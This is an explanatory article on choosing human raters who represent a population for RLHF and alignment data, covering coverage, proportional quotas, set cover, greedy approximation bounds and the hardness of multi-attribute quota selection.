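# Choosing Human Raters Who Represent a Population: Coverage, Quotas and Their Limits in Alignment Data

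## What it means for a few raters to stand in for a population

Representative rater selection is the problem of choosing a small group of people whose judgments can stand in for those of a much larger population when developers train or test an AI model. Developers need these judgments because large language models, the systems behind chatbots, at first learn only to continue text like their training data, including anything false or harmful in it. Developers then use human judgments of the model's answers to steer it towards better ones. The people who judge the answers, called raters or annotators, number from a few dozen to a few thousand, while the finished model may have many millions of users.

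### From ratings to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the best-known technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into four steps. First, raters rank several answers to the same prompt by a criterion such as harmlessness. If more than one rater judged the same answers, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. They then fit a reward model, which scores any answer, so that its scores match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Finally, they train the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A common variant, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. With either technique, the raters' choices affect the model's answers to questions that no rater saw.

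The projects that published details used very few raters. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documentation of six model families and found early projects with 30 to 40 raters and 50,000 to 200,000 comparisons. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Of these, 53 per cent came from Southeast Asia and 17 per cent from the United States, three quarters were under 35, and 90 per cent had a university degree. Developers have since published almost no such details. Most of the data for this stage now come from other models, according to the Llama and Qwen documentation that Chalkidis cites, and some 2025 reports leave it unclear whether human comparisons were used at all. The early figures are therefore a poor guide to present practice. People still make important choices when models do the rating. In constitutional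 AI, a model judges answers against written principles, and Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that somebody has to decide who contributes to those principles.

The choice of raters matters because people judge differently. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two public preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30 per cent of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. The usual mathematics assumes roughly that all raters' choices reflect a single true reward function, apart from noise, which does not fit these data well. Developers who ignore differences between raters can end up with a model that fits its intended population badly, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human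 Feedback* (2026), a statistical review.

### Population, pool and panel

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) distinguish three groups that are easy to confuse, each of which can cause a different problem. The target population is everyone whose judgments the data should reflect. The pool is everyone who is available and willing to serve. The panel is the people the developer picks from the pool.

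A developer can aim at the wrong population, or at none in particular. The statistical review treats deciding what to estimate as the central challenge, ahead of fitting a richer model. The obvious candidates for the population are the model's users, the citizens of a country and the people the model affects, and these can be quite different people. When a system screens job applications, for example, recruiters use it but applicants bear the consequences. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone affected and note that small children and animals would need others to speak for them. Sana and colleagues take the adults of the United States. No selection algorithm can make this choice, because every algorithm in the field takes a population or a pool as input.

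The pool may then fail to match the population. Survey researchers call the list of people a survey could reach its sampling frame. *TED-On* (2019), a framework for errors in online data, stresses that a faulty frame introduces error before anyone draws a sample. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for correcting skewed samples, gives the example of a magazine that mispredicted an election because its frame did not account for who the voters were. Sana and colleagues' own experiment had a milder version of this problem. They matched a panel to American figures for seven attributes, including age, religion and education, but drew it from an international pool without filtering by location, so it contained people from several countries. The quotas could not correct for this because country was not one of the seven attributes.

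Some people are more willing to serve as raters than others, which skews the pool further. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, do not represent the users of most systems, the people affected by them, or even the populations of the regions where the workers live. They note that workers in the United States are younger and more often white than the country's population. Xu and colleagues recommend following survey practice by defining the population first, recruiting through several channels, and setting quotas for each group.

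The last source of error is the selection of a panel from the pool. A small random panel differs from its pool by chance, and a developer who takes whoever answers first favors fast responders, in addition to the existing bias toward people willing to take part. Fleisig and colleagues also warn that without a cap on the number of ratings per person, a dataset may mainly reflect its most prolific raters, even if the panel is well balanced.

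Of all these errors, only the error due to chance shrinks as the panel grows. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* that the others remain just as large in large datasets. If nobody over 75 volunteers, a panel of 5,000 will have no members over 75, just like a panel of 50.

Even a perfectly representative panel can give poor data, because people often answer questions on which they have no settled view. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from RLHF data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The inconsistency was systematic, so filtering for consistency could also make the panel less representative by changing whose views remain.

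### Three meanings of "representative"

*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) says representativeness is at root the ability of one thing to stand for another. The term's meanings have different practical and moral implications, so choosing representative raters requires choosing a meaning. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) recounts that the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller found six usages in 1979, one of which was calling a sample representative without giving a reason. Coverage, proportionality and closeness matter most for choosing raters, because each can be stated as an exact requirement for an algorithm to meet.

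A small example shows how they differ. Suppose four people volunteer, and the developer records three attributes for each person: age group (1 for under 35, 2 for 35 to 54, 3 for 55 and over), region (1 for north, 2 for centre, 3 for south) and first language (1, 2 or 3).

| Rater | Age group | Region | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 |

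In short, A = (1,1,1), B = (2,2,2), C = (3,3,3) and D = (1,2,3).

Coverage means that every listed group has at least one member in the sample, even if the group's share of the sample doesn't match its share of the population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compare this to Noah's Ark. Raters A, B and C together cover all nine values, but at most three of the 27 intersections (one intersection is people over 55 in the north who speak language 2). Coverage is the right aim when leaving out a group would mean missing a kind of problem altogether, as in a search for harmful answers. It is a bad basis for an unweighted average, because a group with 2 per cent of the population and one seat in ten gets five times its proportional weight in the result.

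Proportionality means that each group has the same share of the panel as of the population. A proportional panel is a miniature of the population, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compare to a model train set. If half of the population is under 35, half lives in the centre and half speaks language 3, with the rest split evenly between the other values, then A, B, C and D together match every share exactly, while A, B and C alone do not. A developer who wants to know what the public thinks on average needs something like this. But a group with 2 per cent of the population would get only 0.4 of a place on a panel of 20, and the problem gets worse with each attribute the developer crosses with the others, because the resulting groups become too small to balance. Practical schemes therefore mostly set quotas on one attribute at a time.

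Closeness means that everyone in the population has somebody similar on the panel. If the distance between two people is the number of attributes on which they differ, someone with D's profile is at distance 2 from each of A, B and C. The panel of A, B and C covers D's age group, region and language, yet none of its members shares more than one attribute with D. Although D isn't needed for coverage, D would be the best choice for a one-person panel if the aim were the smallest total distance to all four volunteers, with a total of 6 against 8 for any of the others.

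Closeness also has stricter versions, which apply to groups rather than averages. In *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024), any part of the population is entitled to its proportional share of the seats, whether or not anyone has listed it as a group. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) includes a related condition, under which, with 20 seats for 1,000 people, any 50 people who are all within some distance of one another must have a panel member within that distance of at least one of them. Such requirements are useful when nobody trusts the list of groups, or when an attribute is a matter of degree, like age. The developer still has to choose which attributes to use in computing distances. There is also no settled way to measure a person's similarity to a whole panel. *Boosting Sortition* compares a 40-year-old with two panels, one with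 members aged 20, 40, 40 and 60 and the other with members aged 30, 30, 50 and 50. The average age gap is ten years for both, but only the first panel includes someone of the same age.

Fairness to the volunteers is separate from representativeness. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024) gives the usual definition, that a procedure is fair if every member of the population has the same probability of selection. Because this definition covers only the draw and not its outcome, a perfectly fair draw can produce a lopsided panel.

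### What the raters are there to do

Whether a panel needs to be representative at all depends on the purpose of the ratings, which Coyne argues developers rarely state. Raters may be there to decide cases the designers have no time for, in the way the designers would have decided them. The best raters are then those who best imitate the designers' judgment, and the developer may drop those who diverge from it. Complaints about demographic balance are misplaced when raters have this role.

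Ratings may instead serve as evidence, in which case the choice of raters depends on the question. For a question of fact, such as a safe dose of a medicine, the developer should look for expertise. Experience can count as expertise too. People in a given situation may foresee harms that outsiders miss, so including a wide range of raters matters more than matching exact population shares. For a question about what the community finds offensive, the default is a panel that mirrors the community, and its members need no special qualification.

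Under the third model, the raters have authority. Like a small legislature's, their decisions bind the developer because of who they are, whether or not the developer agrees. Coyne holds that only a random or representative group could have this authority, and only if the designers consent to it. So a company that convenes a perfectly representative group but keeps the right to overrule it has collected evidence about public opinion without giving the group any authority.

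Coyne found all of these models in published work, with very different rules for choosing raters. The InstructGPT researchers openly used extension. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened out most candidates who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. Anthropic's 2022 project, which Coyne classes as evidence, chose crowdworkers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and did not filter them by agreement. For authority, Coyne points to jury learning, a method that lets a developer set which groups decide a classifier's verdict and in what proportions, and to a training method that gives priority to the groups a model serves worst. Both methods use judgments already in a dataset rather than recruiting a representative panel. Some projects' practices also conflicted with their aims. Anthropic's researchers, for example,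 valued their raters' independent judgment but discussed hard cases with them in a shared chat channel. The survey covers a modest number of papers and relies mainly on developers' own accounts, so it is better evidence of how developers justified their choices than of how common each choice is.

Coyne advises splitting the work by question, using the designers' preferences for tone, community opinion for offensiveness and an authoritative panel for politically contested topics. That would take several panels, chosen by different rules. It would also leave a good deal of power with the developer, who decides how to classify each question.

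### Borrowing from citizens' assemblies

For cases that call for a representative panel, Conitzer and colleagues proposed that developers borrow from citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary residents are selected by lot, usually within quotas, to deliberate on a public question. They also mention stratified sampling, elected representatives and schemes in which people delegate their say to others. By their demanding test, a panel succeeds if training on its feedback gives approximately the model that feedback from all stakeholders would have given. Selection algorithms control only the panel's composition. A panel with the right composition meets the test only to the extent that the recorded attributes predict people's judgments, and they often predict them weakly.

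Even the modest aim can be hard to compute, because the value of choosing one person can depend on who else is chosen, as it does when one person fills gaps in several attributes at once. The number of possible groups doesn't by itself make the problem hard. There are about 17 trillion ways to pick 10 people from a pool of 100, yet anyone can find the ten oldest by sorting a list. Many problems in which the choices affect each other are NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance quickly, and that none exists unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so a particular pool of a few hundred people may still be easy.

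When finding an exact answer would take too long, researchers look for a fast algorithm with an approximation guarantee, a proven limit on how far its answer can fall short of the best one. *Prompt Optimization Across Multiple Agents for Representing Diverse Human Populations* (2025) addresses a typical case, picking a set of AI agents so that people have, on average, an agent close to them. Exhaustive search takes time that grows exponentially with the number of agents in the set. A greedy algorithm instead adds one agent at a time, always the one that most reduces the average distance. It is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the largest possible reduction from a fixed starting value. If that value is 10 and the best set would bring the average down to 1, the guaranteed reduction is about 5.7 out of a possible 9. The greedy set could therefore leave people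 at an average distance of 4.3, more than four times the optimum.

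## Covering every attribute value with as few raters as possible

A developer who wants every listed attribute value on the panel can look for the smallest panel that includes them all, a problem computer scientists call set cover. If the developer can afford only k raters, the problem is instead to find the k people who together cover the most values, which is called maximum coverage.

Set cover starts with a universe of n elements and a list of subsets that together contain all of them. The task is to find the fewest subsets whose union is the whole universe (Melder, 2021, *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results*). Here the elements are attribute values, and each subset is one volunteer's values. Rater A from the earlier example is the subset containing age group 1, region 1 and language 1. A volunteer has exactly one value of each attribute, so with d attributes every subset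 has exactly d elements. Much of what follows depends on this fixed size, which general set cover does not require.

A, B and C are the smallest panel in that example, because two raters could cover at most six of the nine values.

One rater per value is often too few, because one 60-year-old's answers are weak evidence of what people over 55 think. The developer can instead require r raters for every value, a version of the problem known as set multicover. This is possible only if the pool has at least r volunteers with each value. The example has no solution for r = 2 because B is the only volunteer in age group 2. The developer would have to recruit more people or relax the requirement.

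### The greedy algorithm

The standard method for both problems adds one rater at a time:

1. Start with an empty panel and a list of all the values.
2. For each remaining volunteer, count how many values still on the list that person has.
3. Add the volunteer with the highest count to the panel, choosing freely among ties, and cross that person's values off the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty or, for maximum coverage, until the panel has k members.

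If each value needs r raters, it starts with r open places, and a volunteer's count is the number of their values that still have an open place.

In the example all four volunteers start with a count of three, so the first choice is a free one. If the algorithm happens to start with A, it goes on to B and C and finds the smallest panel. If it starts with D, it does worse:

| Rater added | New values | Values covered so far |
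|---|---|---|
| D | age group 1, region 2, language 3 | 3 |
| A | region 1, language 1 | 5 |
| B | age group 2, language 2 | 7 |
| C | age group 3, region 3 | 9 |

The algorithm now needs four raters where three suffice. With only three seats, it stops at seven of the nine values.

A few simple steps can improve the greedy panel with little extra computation. A developer can drop any rater whose values are all covered by others on the finished panel, which removes D here. With three seats, swapping D for C raises the total from seven to nine. The developer can also run the algorithm from several starting raters and keep the best result. None of these steps is guaranteed to find the best panel, so it still matters how bad the plain greedy answer can be.

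### Why greedy covers at least 63 per cent of the maximum

The proof for maximum coverage is short. Let M be the largest number of values that any k raters can cover, and suppose the greedy panel has covered c values so far. The best panel of k raters covers M values, so its members together have at least M − c values that the greedy panel lacks. At least one of them therefore has at least (M − c)/k of those missing values. The greedy algorithm always adds the rater who covers the most new values, so its next rater adds at least (M − c)/k.

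Each step thus closes at least a fraction 1/k of the gap between the greedy panel's coverage and M. The gap starts at M, so after k steps it is at most (1 − 1/k)^k × M. Since (1 − 1/k)^k is always below 1/e, the greedy panel covers at least 1 − 1/e of the maximum, or about 63 per cent. The guarantee is slightly higher for small panels, at 70 per cent for three seats and 64 per cent for twenty.

The run that started with D covered seven values, the fewest the proof allows. With M = 9 and k = 3, the first rater must add at least three values, which leaves a gap of six. The second must add at least two, leaving four. The third must add at least 4/3, which means two because values come in whole numbers, and this brings the total to seven.

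The argument uses only one special property of coverage, that a rater adds less to a larger panel. D would add three values to an empty panel, two once A is on it, one after A and B, and none after A, B and C. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. Formally, a function f that gives each panel a score is submodular if, whenever panel S is part of a larger panel T and x is someone outside both,

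f(S with x) − f(S) ≥ f(T with x) − f(T).

The proof needs diminishing returns to move from the group to a single person. If k raters jointly add M − c values, their separate contributions must sum to at least M − c, because nobody contributes more after the others than before them. Without diminishing returns, two raters might each be useless alone but valuable together. For example, if the score counted only conversations between speakers of a rare language, one speaker would add nothing without a second, and an algorithm that judges people one by one could overlook both.

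Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978) proved in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I* that the guarantee holds for any submodular function, provided that adding a member never lowers the score and an empty panel scores zero. The developer can therefore give some values more weight than others, or count up to r raters per value, and still have the 63 per cent guarantee. The guarantee for choosing AI agents that resemble a population rests on the same theory. For some scores, such as total age, a person's contribution doesn't depend on who else is on the panel. Laitila and Moilanen (2015) note that greedy selection is then exactly optimal, which is why sorting is enough to find the ten oldest people in a pool.

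*A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (Feige, 1998) shows that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for maximum coverage can improve on the 63 per cent guarantee by more than a negligible amount. This result applies to arbitrary collections of sets. Raters with a handful of attributes are a special case, and better guarantees may be possible for them.

### How much larger than necessary the panel can be

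When the aim is the smallest panel, the useful guarantee is a limit on the number of raters the greedy algorithm selects. To derive it, suppose that whenever the algorithm adds a rater who brings m new values, each of those values gets a weight of 1/m. Each rater's weights sum to 1, so the total weight equals the size of the greedy panel.

Now take any member of the smallest possible panel and look at the charges on that person's d values, in the order in which the greedy panel covered them. Just before it covered the first of these values, all d were still open, so adding this very person would have brought d new values. The greedy algorithm chose somebody at least as good, so the charge on the first value was at most 1/d. By the same reasoning the charge on the second was at most 1/(d − 1), and so on up to 1 for the last. Each member of the smallest panel therefore accounts for at most

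1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/d

seats in the greedy panel, and the greedy panel is at most that many times as large as the smallest one. The factor is 1.5 for two attributes, 1.83 for three and 2.59 for seven. In the example the limit is 1.83 × 3, or 5.5 raters, and the bad run used four.

The guarantee also holds for multicover. *Set Cover / Wolsey's generalization*, an entry on the algorithms site algnotes, explains that Wolsey's theorem on integer-valued submodular functions applies to multicover. The factor still depends only on how many open places one rater can fill, which is at most d regardless of r.

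In general set cover, a single set can contain almost the whole universe, so d can be nearly as large as n. The sum then grows like the natural logarithm of n, and the guarantee is usually stated as follows: the greedy algorithm picks at most ln n + 1 times the smallest number of sets that would suffice. David Johnson published an early proof of this kind in 1974.

It took another four decades to establish that no fast algorithm can do substantially better. Lund and Yannakakis made the first major advance in 1994. As Melder reconstructs their proof, they translated a logical formula into a set cover problem. If some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, a certain number of sets is enough. If none does, every cover needs more sets by a factor that grows with the logarithm of n, the number of elements. A fast algorithm that always came closer to the optimum than that factor would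 therefore determine whether the formula can be satisfied, which no known fast algorithm can do. Feige puts the factor they reached at about 0.72 ln n and raised it to essentially ln n, matching the greedy guarantee, but his proof relied on an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. Moshkovitz (2015), in *The Projection Games Conjecture and the NP-Hardness of ln n-Approximating Set-Cover*, showed that P ≠ NP would suffice if a certain conjecture held. Dinur and Steurer (2013), in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, proved enough of that conjecture to establish that getting within a factor of (1 − ε) ln n of the smallest cover is NP-hard for every ε above zero.

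The logarithmic hardness results for set cover don't apply to choosing raters when the number of recorded attributes is fixed. Those results depend on sets that grow along with the universe, and a person with seven recorded attributes never has more than seven values. With seven attributes of five values each, n is 35, and the general bound of ln n + 1 is about 4.6. The bound based on the number of attributes is 2.59, and it stays there even if a developer replaces five regions with five hundred.

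### Two attributes are easy and three are hard

With one attribute, the smallest panel has one person for each value. With two attributes, a fast algorithm always finds the smallest panel.

If the developer records only age group and region, the volunteers can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each age group on the left, a dot for each region on the right, and a line for each volunteer joining their age group to their region. A panel covers every age group and region if its lines touch every dot. Graph theorists call such a set of lines an edge cover, and you can find the smallest one in two steps. First, you find the largest possible set of lines that share no dots, called a maximum matching. Fast algorithms for this have existed for decades. Then, for each dot the matching leaves untouched, you add any line that reaches it.

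If there are n dots and the matching has m lines, the matching covers 2m dots and the remaining n − 2m need one line each, for a total of n − m lines. No line could cover two of the remaining dots, because it would have belonged in the matching. No panel can be smaller than n − m. In a smallest cover, the lines form separate clusters, each with one more dot than it has lines, so the number of lines is n minus the number of clusters. Taking one line from each cluster gives a matching, so there are at most m clusters and therefore at least n − m lines.

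For A, B, C and D there are six dots, and the lines for A, B and C form a matching of three, so the smallest panel has 6 − 3 = 3 members. The greedy algorithm can select all four raters instead. If it starts with D, who joins age group 1 to region 2, it next adds C for two new values and then has to add both A and B for one new value each.

This method fails with a third attribute, because each volunteer is now a triple of values rather than a line between two dots. The problem becomes NP-hard, and a puzzle called three-dimensional matching shows why. The puzzle has three lists of q items each and a collection of permitted triples, each containing one item from every list. The task is to decide whether some q of these triples use every item exactly once. Richard Karp's 1972 list of 21 NP-complete problems includes both this puzzle and set cover.

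The puzzle becomes a question about raters if the three lists are the values of three attributes and each permitted triple is a volunteer. There are 3q values and each volunteer has three, so q raters can cover every value only if no two of them share one. A panel of q raters that covers every value is therefore a solution to the puzzle. A fast algorithm for finding the smallest panel would also solve three-dimensional matching fast, because a solution exists exactly when the smallest panel has q members. The problem is no easier with four or more attributes, since one can give every volunteer the same value for each additional attribute.

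The problem only becomes hard as the number of attribute values grows. Three attributes with three values each give 27 possible profiles, and a computer can check all 134 million sets of those profiles whether the pool has a hundred people or a million. A developer with seven attributes can't check every set, although general-purpose optimisation software often finds exact answers for pools of a few hundred people. The greedy guarantee matters most when such software fails or takes too long.

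### Intersections

Since a panel that covers every value can still miss most intersections, a developer may put intersections on the list in place of single values. The algorithms stay the same, but the numbers grow quickly. For seven attributes with five values each:

| What the panel must cover | Items on the list | Items one rater covers | Fewest raters conceivable | Fewest with 30 per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
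| Single values | 35 | 7 | 5 | 150 |
| Pairs of values | 525 | 21 | 25 | 750 |
| Triples of values | 4,375 | 35 | 125 | 3,750 |
| Full profiles | 78,125 | 1 | 78,125 | 2,343,750 |

There are 21 ways to choose two attributes and 25 combinations of values for each choice, which gives 525 pairs of values. Each rater covers 21 of them, one for each choice of attributes, so covering all 525 takes at least 25 raters. A real pool will usually require more because it lacks the ideal combination of volunteers. The greedy method's guarantee is also weaker for pairs. Its panel can be up to about 3.65 times as large as the smallest one the pool allows, where 3.65 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/21.

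Choosing raters to cover full profiles takes little computation, even though a longer list usually makes the problem harder. Each rater covers exactly one profile, so the developer takes one person for each profile in the pool. Greedy is exact here because the sum has a single term, 1. But covering all 78,125 profiles would take 78,125 seats, and a pool of 500 people contains at most 500 profiles, so at least 77,625 would be missing however the raters were selected.

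Projects therefore cover some combinations of attribute values but not all. They can cross only a few attributes, as DIVE, a dataset of ratings of AI-generated images, does with 30 intersections. Or they can cover every pair of values from different attributes and leave combinations of three to chance. Covering pairs allows more attributes, but it can miss a group defined by three attributes together.

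### How many people make a group covered

Researchers who study training data use the same idea with a minimum count. In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018), a pattern is a choice of values for some attributes with the rest left open, such as "woman, any age, north". The dataset covers a pattern if at least τ records match it. The developer has to choose τ, and the paper mentions a rule of thumb of about 30 and the survey methodologist Sudman's advice to have 20 to 50 for each minor subgroup. In *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets*, Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2023) use 50 as an example minimum for collections whose attributes nobody has recorded.

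The rule of thumb comes from statistical practice for estimating something about a subgroup. It suits a developer who wants to report what people over 55 think. Someone searching for harmful answers may need only one person to notice each problem, and could reasonably use the seats to cover more intersections instead. The last column of the table shows how choosing 30 affects panel size. Covering single values is still practical, but covering pairs would take a panel as large as those of many big annotation projects.

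If a dataset has too few women over 55, it must also have too few women over 55 in the north, so listing both gaps adds nothing. Asudeh and colleagues therefore report only the most general gaps, those that disappear if any one attribute is removed from the group's description. Even this shorter list can be very long. They prove this with a dataset that has as many yes-or-no attributes as people, in which each person answers yes to a different attribute and no to all the others. With 20 people and a minimum of 11 people per group, this dataset has 184,776 gaps. As such a dataset grows, it has too many gaps for any algorithm to list in a reasonable time. They also prove that it is NP-hard to find the fewest additional records that would close the gaps up to a chosen level of detail, and they use a greedy algorithm for this task.

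Some gaps in coverage don't need to be filled. Asudeh and colleagues give the example of teenagers with graduate degrees, who are very few, and rely on a human expert to rule out such combinations. The expert also chooses the attributes and their level of detail, so much of the result depends on human judgment before any algorithm runs.

One study tested whether filling gaps in a dataset's coverage improves a model, using records of criminal defendants published by the news organisation ProPublica. A classifier that performed acceptably on a random test set could perform badly on minority groups, and adding records from the missing groups improved its performance on them. This supports setting minimum counts for each group in data *about* people. It is weaker evidence for setting them in panels of raters, whose judgments may differ little between groups or vary widely within one.

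### Balancing a panel while covering everything

A panel that covers every listed attribute value can still be unbalanced on an attribute that isn't listed. *Fair Set Cover* (Dehghankar, Raychaudhury and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting each candidate in one demographic group and requiring a fixed share of the panel from each group. The shares can be equal or match the groups' shares of the candidate pool. The task is then to find the smallest panel that covers the listed values and has the required shares.

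Dehghankar and colleagues add people in balanced teams. If the panel needs as many women as men, each round adds the pair of one woman and one man who together cover the most new values. The panel is then balanced after every round, and the greedy algorithm's guarantee of ln n + 1 still holds because each pair acts as one larger set in an ordinary set cover problem. One could also run the ordinary greedy algorithm and then add people from the smaller groups until the panel is balanced, but in the worst case this multiplies the greedy bound by the number of groups.

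The method is slow when the groups are large. Two groups of 1,000 volunteers give a million pairs to compare, and five such groups give a million billion possible teams. A faster version finds a team that adds, on average, at least 63 per cent as many new values as the best team would, but its overall bound is about 1.58 times weaker.

All of this assumes that every group has volunteers to spare. Suppose only five northerners volunteer, the panel must have equal numbers from the north and the south, and covering the list takes at least five southerners. An algorithm that picks a sixth southerner can no longer balance the panel, so only an exact optimum will work. Dehghankar and colleagues use a similar construction to show that even a rough approximation is NP-hard when a group can run out of volunteers. A developer whose pool is short of one group has this problem, and recruiting more people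 will help more than a better algorithm.

In one set of experiments, on collecting survey data, Dehghankar and colleagues compared four methods: ordinary greedy selection, the method that adds people afterwards, the balanced-team algorithm and its faster version. Each person covers every combination of a given number of attributes that he or she matches, and the algorithms had to cover the combinations while keeping a sensitive attribute in balance. The data came from two public datasets that researchers often use to study fairness. Adult has 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and COMPAS has 18,316 records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with race as the sensitive attribute. The researchers measured panel size, running time and a fairness ratio, which is the size of the smallest group on the panel divided by that of the largest when the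 target is equal shares. They report that, across all their experiments, balance added little or nothing to the size of the selection and only slightly increased the running time.

They give exact averages for a related test on 1,986 résumés, in which a team had to cover between 10 and 20 skills, drawn from a list of 218, with equal numbers of men and women:

| Method | Average team size | Average fairness ratio |
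|---|---|---|
| Smallest team, ignoring gender | 3.32 | 0.48 |
| Greedy, ignoring gender | 3.42 | 0.55 |
| Smallest balanced team | 3.75 | 1.00 |
| Faster balanced greedy | 3.90 | 1.00 |

Teams chosen without regard to gender had about twice as many of one gender as of the other. Teams chosen by the greedy algorithm were 3 or 4 per cent larger than the best possible ones, well within the guarantee. Requiring gender balance added an average of 0.43 people, or 13 per cent, to the smallest possible team. Some of that increase is due to rounding, because a team with equal numbers of men and women can't have three members. The percentage increase might well be smaller for a panel of a hundred. Nobody in the census or court records answered a survey, so the experiments can't show whether balanced selection would have produced more accurate opinions.

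### Groups of very different sizes

Coverage doesn't depend on how many people have a value. A region with 1 per cent of the population and a region with 60 per cent each need one seat, or r seats, and after that the greedy algorithm gives no credit for another member from either. This keeps panels small, but it also gives small groups extra weight in an unweighted average, which can reverse a verdict.

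Suppose an attribute has five values, one of which describes 60 per cent of the population. If 90 per cent of that group and 10 per cent of everyone else find a model's answer acceptable, 58 per cent of the population accepts it. On a panel with the same number of raters for each value, the expected share is 26 per cent, so a developer who followed the panel's majority would probably reject an answer that most people accept.

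The developer can correct the average by giving the large group's raters 60 per cent of the total weight. A fifth of the panel then decides most of the result, so the quirks of those few people matter more. The developer can also include population shares in the algorithm's score without losing the 63 per cent guarantee. This helps when there are too few seats to cover everything, because the panel will leave out rare values before common ones, but it still doesn't give the large group a second seat.

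Giving larger groups more seats requires a separate minimum for each attribute value, which multicover can handle. It also requires a maximum for each value, or the remaining seats may go to groups that already have enough. According to lecture notes from the University of Illinois, adding members to a valid solution of a covering problem always leaves it valid. This is no longer true once there are upper limits, because a rater who fills a gap in one attribute may push the panel over the limit on another.

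## Meeting population quotas on several attributes at once

A quota sets a minimum and maximum number of panel members for an attribute value. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 40-person panel that must have between 19 and 21 women. Organisers set most limits in rough proportion to the population because volunteers seldom match it. College graduates, for instance, tend to accept invitations more often than other people.

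Formally, the organiser chooses a panel size k and, for every attribute value v, two whole numbers ℓ(v) and u(v). A panel is valid if it has exactly k members and, for every value v,

ℓ(v) ≤ number of members with value v ≤ u(v).

Coverage is the special case with a minimum of r for each attribute value and no maximum. In *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025) also treat the panel size, k, as a quota. They give every volunteer the same value of an extra attribute and set both the minimum and maximum for that value to k. They report that roughly 20 to 30 attribute values usually have quotas. The ten real panels that Flanigan and colleagues studied had 20 to 170 members and quotas on four to eight attributes. Panels of raters can be similar in size. Sana and colleagues used seven attributes for the 145-person panel they drew from PRISM, a public dataset of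 people's feedback on language models.

### Why quotas apply to single attributes

Quotas on full profiles would control the panel's composition more tightly, but there are too many profiles. With the 78,125 profiles of the earlier example, the average profile would get about a thousandth of a seat on a panel of 100. An older method, constrained approval voting, does set a number of seats for each combination of values, but Lang and Skowron (2015), in *Multi-Attribute Proportional Representation*, consider it impractical for more than a few attributes. The organiser would also need to know how common each profile is, and official statistics rarely break a population down by seven attributes at once.

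The price of single-attribute quotas is that very different panels can satisfy them. Suppose half of a 40-person panel must be under 35 and half must come from the north:

| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35, north | 20 | 10 |
| Under 35, south | 0 | 10 |
| 35 and over, north | 0 | 10 |
| 35 and over, south | 20 | 10 |

Both panels have 20 members under 35 and 20 northerners. If only young southerners find an answer offensive, nobody on the first panel will object to it, but a quarter of the second panel will. An organiser worried about a particular intersection can add a quota for it, but a panel has only enough seats for a few such quotas.

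### Deciding whether a valid panel exists

With quotas on one attribute, the organiser can check whether a valid panel exists by counting. One exists if the pool has enough volunteers to meet each group's minimum, the minimums add up to no more than the panel size k, and the groups can together fill at least k seats without exceeding their maximums.

With two attributes, such as age and region, choosing a panel becomes a network-flow problem, like routing water through pipes of limited capacity. A pipe runs from a source to a junction for each age group, and another runs from a junction for each region to a drain. Each of these pipes must carry an amount between the minimum and maximum for its age group or region. Each volunteer is a pipe of capacity one from their age group to their region. If k whole units flow from source to drain within all the limits, the volunteers whose pipes carry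 a unit form a valid panel. If the limits are whole numbers and any flow satisfies them, some flow in whole units does too, and fast algorithms can find it. *Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and Vishnoi, 2017) likewise gives a fast exact algorithm for a simple voting rule when no candidate belongs to more than two groups.

With three attributes, no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell whether a valid panel exists, unless P equals NP. Suppose each attribute has q values, the panel has q seats, and every limit is 1, so the panel needs exactly one member with each value. Finding a valid panel then means solving three-dimensional matching, the same problem that makes it hard to find the smallest covering panel. A developer who only wants coverage can hire the whole pool, but with quotas it is hard even to tell whether a valid panel exists. This question is NP-complete,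 meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed panel can be checked quickly by counting its members with each value. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) notes that even when a valid panel is known to exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one unless P equals NP.

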